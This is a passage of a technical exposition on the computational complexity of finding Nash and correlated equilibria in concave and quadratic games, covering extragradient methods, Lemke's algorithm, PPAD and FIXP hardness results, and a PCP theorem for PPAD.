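Here Q + Qᵀ has 2s on the diagonal and 0s off it, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If the first player chooses x = 1, the second player's best response is 1. The first player then switches to −1, the second switches to −1, the first returns to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Simultaneous gradient steps converge, but only if they are shorter than 0.2 times the slope.

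In a game that is monotone but not strictly so, gradient steps of any fixed length can fail. If the payoffs are xy and −xy, a step of h times the slope multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium (0, 0) by 1 + h², so the players spiral outwards until they reach the limits of their strategy sets. In the extragradient method, which corrects this, each player takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and moves using the slope at the trial point. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴. With h = ½, the distance shrinks by about 10% per step instead of growing by about 12%.

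A potential also guarantees an equilibrium without randomisation when each player has finitely many options. If the players with payoffs xy and −xy can choose only −1 or 1, there is no such equilibrium, because one of them can always gain by switching.

The potential ranks all outcomes, and in Cournot competition we can compare it with welfare and joint profit. The complementarity objective only measures how far the players are from satisfying their equilibrium conditions, and it needs an extra variable for each constraint. However, we know in advance that its minimum is zero, whereas we don't know the maximum of a potential until we have solved the programme. When a concave potential exists, maximising it is usually simpler than minimising the complementarity objective.

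### Payoffs that are not quadratic

For other payoffs, the KKT conditions are no longer linear, but we can still write them as a variational inequality. The task is to find x* in X such that

F(x*)ᵀ(z − x*) ≥ 0 for every z in X.

If each payoff is differentiable and concave in the player's own strategy, and the players have separate convex strategy sets, the solutions are exactly the equilibria.

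Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 1 and receive payoffs −(x − y)² and −(y − 1 + x²)². The first player does best by choosing x = y, and the second by choosing y = 1 − x². In equilibrium both conditions hold, so both players choose (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. This equilibrium is irrational, but the game is monotone, so we can search for it efficiently.

The ellipsoid method, for example, needs a cut that keeps every solution on one side. At a feasible centre c, monotonicity and the variational inequality give

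F(c)ᵀ(x* − c) ≤ F(x*)ᵀ(x* − c) ≤ 0

for every equilibrium x*. The method can therefore discard all points z with F(c)ᵀ(z − c) > 0. At (½, ½), F is (0, −½), so the cut discards every point with y below ½. With a concave potential this is the same cut as before, because F is then −∇Φ.

### Concave games in general

Without monotonicity, the complementarity problem still describes the equilibria of a quadratic game as long as each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, but minimising zᵀ(Mz + q) is no longer convex. Lemke's algorithm (1965) works on the complementarity problem directly. It introduces an artificial variable and then makes a series of swaps. Whenever one variable reaches zero, its partner in the complementarity condition may become positive. The algorithm finds a solution when the artificial variable reaches zero, but it can also follow an infinite ray without finding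 one. According to *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2023), ruling this out is a recurring difficulty for proofs that use this approach to place a problem in PPAD.

Their own approach uses the arithmetic circuits that Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis used in 2010 to define FIXP, the class of exact fixed-point problems. These circuits can add, subtract, multiply, divide, and take maxima and minima. If they can multiply only by constants and cannot divide, the functions they compute are piecewise linear and the class becomes PPAD. Piecewise linear circuits have rational fixed points. The function 1 − x² from the last example is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies x by itself, and it has an irrational fixed point.

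Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues build a component for piecewise linear circuits that solves each player's optimisation problem if the constraints are linear and the slopes of the objective are piecewise linear. Quadratic payoffs have linear slopes, so finding an exact equilibrium of a quadratic game is in PPAD if the strategy sets are bounded polyhedra and each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. For general concave payoffs, the exact problem is FIXP-complete, as Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed in their earlier paper.

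Every case in the table has rational data, bounded strategy sets, and payoffs concave in each player's own strategy. In the quadratic cases, the strategy sets are also polyhedra.

| Type of game | Finding an exact equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Quadratic and monotone | Polynomial time |
| Quadratic with a potential that may not be concave | CLS-complete |
| Any quadratic game | PPAD-complete |
| Any concave game | FIXP-complete |

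### Correlated equilibria are hard too

In a finite game with a payoff table, the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the mediator's probabilities, so linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Researchers therefore regarded correlated equilibria as easier to compute than Nash equilibria. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is not true of concave games. In these games, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players, when each chooses d numbers between 0 and 1 and has a payoff that is quadratic in their own strategy.

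The proof uses an imitation game with payoffs −‖x − y‖² and −‖y − f(x)‖², where f is a function whose fixed points are hard to find. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. The example with 1 − x² has this form. In a correlated equilibrium, the first player follows a recommendation x only if x is the average of the y's that accompany it. Similarly, each recommended y must be the average of the accompanying values of f(x). So every recommended x is an average of values of f at recommended points. The paper calls a finite set of points with this property a fixed set.

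A fixed set may contain no fixed point. If f(x) = 1 − x, then {0, 1} is a fixed set, because f swaps its two points, but the only fixed point is ½. To prevent this, we can slow f down by replacing it with (1 − α)x + αf(x) for a small α, which has the same fixed points. With α = ¼, the points 0 and 1 move only to 0.25 and 0.75, and neither 0 nor 1 is an average of those. One speed is enough for short cycles. For general fixed sets, the proof uses copies of f slowed to several different speeds, and the same averaging weights must work for all of them. At some speed the points must then nearly coincide, and one of them is close to a fixed point.

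The hardness holds when the mediator may use at most dᶜ joint choices, for any fixed c, and the required accuracy is a sufficiently small inverse power of d. The limit on joint choices matters because applying f repeatedly gives an approximate fixed set with a number of points proportional to 1/ε. Whether or not PPAD problems are hard, any algorithm that can only evaluate the payoffs needs a number of evaluations exponential in d/log d.

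These games are quadratic in a weaker sense than the quadratic games above, because the second payoff need not be quadratic in x and y together. It contains f(x), which can be any function that is easy to evaluate. In a strictly monotone quadratic game with bounded strategy sets, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, which the quadratic programme finds.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) also studies players who consider only a restricted family of deviations, such as low-degree polynomials of the recommendation. When the number of players is fixed and each payoff is quadratic in the player's own strategy, an equilibrium against such deviations can be computed in polynomial time. For general concave payoffs, computing one is at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a contraction, a function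 that brings points closer together. That problem has no known polynomial-time algorithm when distance can be measured by any norm.

### What the PCP theorem for PPAD changes

OpenAI's "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, concerns generalised circuits, in which gates impose arithmetic and logical conditions on variables between 0 and 1 and can form cycles. The theorem states that satisfying such a circuit approximately is PPAD-hard, even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely.

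When every condition must hold, approximation was already known to be hard, for example in the polymatrix games with two actions per player described earlier. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, finding an ε-equilibrium of these games is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/12, by a 2024 theorem cited in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026). Since polymatrix games are quadratic games, quadratic games are hard in general even when a coarse approximation is enough, and this follows without the new theorem. For generalised circuits themselves, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant error from 1/6 upwards.

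The new theorem matters for problems where some conditions may fail, and for proofs that need this tolerance. For correlated equilibria in games where each payoff is linear in each player's own strategy and the strategy sets are polyhedra, it extends the hardness result in *Fixed Sets* from exponentially small errors to errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game. *Fixed Sets* states this extension as conditional on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) also relies on the conjecture, to extend a hardness result to constant errors. Hylland-Zeckhauser models allocate goods by letting people use artificial money to buy chances of receiving them.

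The theorem can allow only a limited fraction of the gates to fail, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for any constant error when more than a fifth may fail.
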